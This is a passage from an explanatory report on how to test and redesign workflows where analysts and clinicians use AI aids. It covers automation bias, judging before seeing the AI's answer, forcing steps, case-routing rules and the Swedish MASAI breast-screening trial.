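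An agency can still run a test when the work is secret, though secrecy limits who can run it. The Department of Defense manual explicitly covers systems under special access controls, which apply to some of the most closely guarded US programmes. Staff with the right clearances can test on real reports and publish the method and error rates without the contents. Outsiders then can't check the cases or the answer key, so a second team inside the agency should check them.

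The hardest objection to answer is that the supplier may replace the model before the study ends. METR's finding that AI slowed software developers was out of date within about a year. The agency can require the supplier to keep one version unchanged during the test, but analysts may be waiting for a better version by the time the results arrive.

The reports, the answer key and the results of analysts working alone remain useful because they don't depend on the model, so the tester can run the new version over the same reports in an afternoon. Ben-Michael and colleagues did something similar when they compared the language model Llama 3 with the judge on cases from before the model existed, and it did worse than the judge. This kind of comparison can't show how people would use the new model, so the desk still has to repeat the test with analysts who use the aid, concentrating on the new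 version's errors. If the desk can't finish even that before the next version arrives, it should update less often.

### Cheaper substitutes

Language models can simulate users at almost no cost, but in the medical chatbot trial, simulated patients did not predict well how real people performed. Testers could still use simulated analysts to rehearse the procedure, find a broken screen or suggest difficult cases. Before using them to estimate how many of the AI's errors analysts would accept, testers should compare their results with those from an earlier test with real analysts.

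Experts can also assess a tool without a trial. *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis* (Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues, 2023) presents an expert evaluation that considers how tools can support analysts without creating inappropriate trust. Experienced analysts may spot a confusing screen or a missing source in minutes, but their opinions predict less reliably how often they would accept a wrong answer late in a busy shift.

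Small recurring tests are the best of the substitutes, because they use the real analysts, the current model and ordinary working conditions. A desk could add a few seeded reports each week and hold a short session without the aid each quarter. A small desk will need months to collect enough cases, and by then the model may have changed. Recurring tests are also a poor basis for deciding whether to buy an aid, since the desk has to adopt it before the tests can begin. For an aid that could contribute to a missed attack, the desk should run the larger test first and use the small ones to find out when that test's result no longer holds.

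## Redesigning the workflow, and how one remedy can cause another failure

When a test shows that analysts accept too many of an aid's errors, the desk can keep the software but change when analysts see its answers, on which cases, in what form, and what they must do before accepting them. Each of these changes takes time or means losing some of the aid's correct answers, so a change that fixes one failure can cause another.

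### Judging first

Making their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer helped the trainee teachers, whose AI was wrong half the time, but not the US doctors, whose AI was very good. The trainees' results allow a rough estimate of how often an AI must be wrong for judging first to improve overall accuracy. Judging first raised their accuracy by 16.2 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 1 point when the AI was right. If those figures are correct, the procedure helps overall when the AI is wrong in more than about 6% of cases. But the 1-point loss is very uncertain, and if the true loss were 5 points, the threshold would be about 24%.

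The procedure also takes time, because the analyst has to do the whole job before getting any help. In the experiment by Everett and colleagues, doctors who judged first took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw the AI's output first. That difference could be due to chance, but six of the doctors who judged first hadn't followed the instructions on every case, and excluding them widened the gap to a statistically significant 92 seconds. At the warning desk, a proportional slowdown would cut the reports read in a shift from 200 to about 175.

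People who have already worked out an answer may also pay less attention to advice. A third of the doctors who judged first asked the AI nothing beyond the required input, compared with a ninth of those who saw its answer first. Still, all of them changed something in their own answers after reading the AI's.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested whether it matters when people in a hurry see AI advice. Participants played doctors who used a set of rules to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Depending on the condition, they saw an AI's recommendation before answering, after a first answer, never, or in a random mixture of these. In the larger of two experiments, with 316 people, those under time pressure answered faster when they saw the recommendation first, but they also followed more of the wrong ones.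 The researchers did not see this pattern without time pressure. Judging first may therefore protect analysts most when they are short of time, which is also when it is hardest to fit in.

### Making people pause or give reasons

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick acceptance of a suggestion and makes people think. Medicine and aviation used such steps long before AI. Examples in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) include checklists and a rule that doctors consider another diagnosis before settling on one. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs with 199 people using an AI aid. The designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. But people rated the most effective designs worst, and the benefit went mostly to people who enjoy hard thinking.

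Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy hard thinking. *Who Does What?* mentions research in which forcing steps made automation bias worse or added to doctors' alert fatigue. An analyst who had to tick "I have checked the source" forty times a shift, for instance, would probably start ticking without checking, and the next reader would then have false confidence in the source.

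Asking for written reasons also changes which answer is easier to give. The online workers who checked emissions figures let more errors through when they had to type a new figure to reject the one shown. A team that requires reasons only for accepting the aid's answer would push its analysts the other way, towards rejecting correct answers. Requiring reasons for both accepting and rejecting removes this bias but means more writing.

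Making checking easier may work better than making acceptance harder. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only if checking took less effort than doing the task unaided. For an analyst, a link that opens the original report at the relevant sentence might help more than a compulsory ten-second delay.

### Attention signals and action signals

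An AI aid can mark a decision as important (an attention signal) or recommend a particular answer (an action signal). Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared the two with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. They describe the experiment in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* The players played full games. In some, the AI revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only flagged the same moments, and in the rest it gave no help.

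Both kinds of signal improved play. Action signals, which revealed the best move, helped more on that move, but players then made more mistakes and took longer over the following moves, where they had no help. Poulidis and colleagues call this the "uncharted waters" effect. They think the advice interrupts players' own planning and reduces their effort. Attention signals, which only alerted players to a critical move, led them to slow down and think, which improved both that move and the ones after it. Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of an action signal from an attention signal alone, while weaker players got less.

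A strong chess move recommended by an AI may lead to a position that the player doesn't understand. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* describes an AI that recommends moves according to how well a person of that level is likely to continue, rather than how well a chess engine would. In a test with 20 players and 600 games, its help improved the results of weak and middling players. Similarly, an analyst who accepts an AI's explanation of a troop movement may struggle with the next ten reports, because she has to interpret them using a theory she didn't work out herself.

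The chess AI was almost never wrong, so the experiment tested action signals under favourable conditions. At a warning desk, a false attention signal wastes a few minutes, whereas a false recommendation may also give the analyst the wrong answer. But attention signals can still cause omission errors, because analysts may relax when no alert appears. Responding to them also takes time and skill that a new recruit on a busy shift may not have.

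### Showing the aid only on some cases

A desk can also hide the aid's answer on cases where it tends to mislead. In the Stanford X-ray experiment, the AI's uncertain predictions made radiologists less accurate. Swaroop and colleagues describe research by Noti and Chen on predicting whether people will reoffend. Noti and Chen trained software to show the AI's recommendation only when the AI was more likely to be right than the person making the prediction, and the final predictions improved.

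Showing people an aid less often can make them rely on it more, a complication called the scarcity effect. In the larger alien experiment, people without time pressure who saw the AI first on only some of the puzzles followed its wrong advice more than people who saw it first on all of them. The effect was not significant under time pressure, perhaps because people were already relying on the AI so much. If the software shows only answers that are likely to be right, the extra reliance is mostly reasonable. But some of those answers will still be wrong, and analysts will check them less.

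### Which cases to automate, assist or leave to people

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) offers a method for making this choice without testing every possible workflow. The method applies to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true, and needs an AI whose probabilities are calibrated.

Let *x* be the AI's probability that the statement is true. Software that picks the more likely answer is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The planner measures *V*(*x*), the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see the probability *x*. If the software's probability of being right is higher than *V*(*x*), the software should decide alone; otherwise, a person should decide.

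Agarwal and colleagues measured *V* with 1,501 members of the US public, who each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each right answer. The AI was GPT-4o without web access. Some points on the curve show how the choice works:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Software alone is right | People who see that probability are right | Who should decide |
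|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | Software |
| 50% | 50% | 62% | People |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | People |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | Software |

Over the whole range, people did better when the AI's probability was between about 33% and 69%.

The shape of the curve also determines whether people should see the probability. Suppose half the statements have a probability of 24% and half have 81%. People who see these figures are right 76% of the time on average. If they saw only the average probability, about 52%, they would be right roughly 63% of the time. Showing the exact figure is better whenever the curve sags in the middle. If people stopped trying whenever the AI was sure, the curve could drop at the ends, and a vaguer signal might be better.

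All this assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, and not on the wording or on which other cases the software decides. To test the assumption, the researchers used the curve to predict the results of different workflows, then tried them on 2,000 new people. Each person judged eight statements in each of five workflows:

| Workflow | Share right |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's probabilities | 68.9% |
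| People decide everything and see the exact probabilities | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough probabilities | 72.5% |
| Software decides the confident cases, and people decide the rest without its probabilities | 74.7% |
| Software decides the confident cases, and people decide the rest with its probabilities | 74.9% |

The predictions from the first group were within about 1.6 points of these results. The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, and people improved on that only when the software decided the cases where its confidence was high. Showing people its probabilities on the remaining, less certain cases then made no significant difference.

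When the AI was confident, people lost accuracy because they didn't follow it enough. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it gave even odds, but this did little harm to accuracy. People followed the AI too little mainly because they were overconfident in their own evidence. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. In a later, unplanned analysis, correcting this overconfidence would have added 1.7 points to their accuracy, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. The radiologists, by contrast, weighed their own evidence about right but gave the AI's too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities better but distrust outsiders more. If so, training that works on one group may not work on the other.

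A planner can also use the method to estimate the effect of a better model before testing it on people. GPT-5.6 Sol with web access classified 86.4% of the statements correctly. According to the curve, people who saw its probabilities on every statement would be right only 83.0% of the time. The best mixture would still give people 13.9% of the statements, but would reach just 86.7% accuracy. These estimates assume that people would react to a newer model's "80%" exactly as they did to GPT-4o's.

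A warning desk couldn't use the rule as it is, because the rule counts all errors equally. If 100 reports each have a 2% chance of being important, software that discards them all is right 98% of the time. Analysts who read them might miss one of the two important reports and send four false warnings, which makes them right 95% of the time, so the rule would let the software discard the reports. But if a miss is as bad as 100 false warnings, discarding the reports does as much harm as 200 false warnings, while using the analysts does as much as 104. The method can use such weights, but the desk has to choose them. The desk would also need enough cases with known answers to draw the curve. Participants in this experiment learned the right answer after every statement, which analysts rarely do.

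### A whole workflow in Swedish breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a workflow like this on real patients. Normally, two radiologists read each woman's breast X-ray. In the AI-supported workflow, software scored every examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

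Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one workflow or the other. An early analysis of the first 80,033, which Sánchez summarises, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports the final detection figures and the drop in workload, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the other results.

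| | AI-supported workflow | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Reading workload fell by 44%, from 200 readings per 100 women to about 112, so roughly one woman in eight had a second reader.

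Interval cancers are those diagnosed between two screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last one. They were the trial's main outcome because they include cancers that the screening missed. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance that the new workflow would pass if its interval cancer rate was less than 20% higher than without AI. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the workflow passed only narrowly because the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports the 12% as a reduction caused by AI, which the trial did not establish.

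The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, or might never have caused harm. The European experts consider finding most of them a real benefit, because they were small and invasive but had not spread to the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up would provide stronger evidence.

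A reader study, in which radiologists judge a set of old scans, could not have produced these results. It can measure whether the software's marks help a radiologist notice a tumour, but the main danger of this workflow was that a single radiologist would miss a cancer in a low-scoring scan on an ordinary day, when almost every scan is healthy. The trial could detect such a miss as an interval cancer. It also measured how much work the workflow saved under normal conditions, and its results reflected any carelessness or extra attention the scores caused.

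The MASAI trial can't separate the effects of the parts of the workflow, however, so the gain may have come from the marks, the scores or the way the programme used its second readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, which instead used AI as a third reader whose results the two radiologists didn't see. The MASAI result also comes from one version of the software. In a study of past scans, that version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. An update therefore changes which women get a second reader, even if the written procedure stays the same.

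These results also did not measure changes in the radiologists' skill, which would have required testing them without AI before and after. If the same radiologists read for both groups, any loss of skill could even have made the new workflow look better by comparison.

### Scheduled manual practice

The usual proposal for preserving skill is to have people work without the aid at set times. Trials of such schedules are hard to find, and the Polish colonoscopy results are a reason for caution. The doctors in that study did almost half of their later colonoscopies without the AI. If the AI caused the fall in their unaided detection rate, working without it that often did not prevent the fall.

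Practice on live cases also reduces accuracy. If the analysts in the earlier outage example did a fifth of their 1,900 routine judgements by hand, they would get 15% of those 380 wrong instead of 5%, adding 38 errors a year. The practice might prevent up to ten errors in a crisis. It is worthwhile only if it works and a crisis error is at least about four times as harmful as a routine one.

Practising on old reports avoids the extra errors. It also lets analysts see the right answer afterwards, which live work seldom does. But it takes hours away from the current queue, so a team that is already overloaded will be tempted to cancel it.

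### Remedies that work against each other

De Brito Duarte and Campos, in *Looking For Cognitive Bias In AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, warn that explanations and forcing steps may reduce some biases and worsen others. The same is true of simpler changes at the warning desk:

- More caveats add reading. If every report carries a note that takes ten seconds to read, analysts get through 187 reports a shift instead of 200.
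- Stricter filtering hides evidence. If managers relieve an overloaded desk by making the aid flag 100 reports instead of 400, two of the ten important reports end up in the pile that analysts seldom search.
- A compulsory second look slows a crisis desk. A reviewer who needs five minutes for each warning can clear 12 an hour. If 20 arrive every hour, 24 are waiting after three hours, and the last of them will wait two hours more.
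- Withholding the aid gives up its correct answers. If it is right on 12 of 20 doubtful cases, hiding it protects analysts from eight wrong answers and deprives them of 12 right ones.

These drawbacks can also lead to a chain of changes. Suppose a desk has its analysts make their own judgments before seeing the AI's, to reduce anchoring. They now read 175 reports instead of 200, so the managers tighten the filter to pass only that many. The filter then hides a report that contradicts the others, and the managers add a note to every list saying that the list may be incomplete. Each step is sensible, but the desk now reads less than before, and its analysts will soon stop noticing the note.

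### Testing the remedy

A remedy therefore needs the same test as the original workflow, with the existing procedure as the comparison. The tester has to measure the failure that the change should reduce and also the ones it might cause. A test of judging first might produce these invented results:

| | Ordinary shift | Crisis shift |
|---|---|---|
| Aid first: wrong answers accepted | 20% | 30% |
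| Judging first: wrong answers accepted | 12% | 18% |
| Aid first: important reports found, out of 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Judging first: important reports found, out of 10 | 8 | 5 |

If we tested only on ordinary shifts, we would recommend that analysts judge before seeing the aid's answer. In the crisis, analysts who judge first still accept fewer of the aid's errors, but they run out of time and miss two additional important reports.

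The managers might decide to use the procedure on ordinary shifts and suspend it in a crisis. This is a third workflow and needs its own test, because analysts may not fully change their behavior when the rule changes. In the smaller of the two alien experiments, 159 people worked in five-minute blocks with and without a timer. Once they had worked under the timer, they behaved much the same after it was removed. Analysts who get used to taking the aid's answer first during a crisis may likewise keep relying on it afterward, even if they formally follow the procedure. The tester should therefore include some ordinary shifts after the crisis shift and check whether the share of accepted errors returns to 12%.
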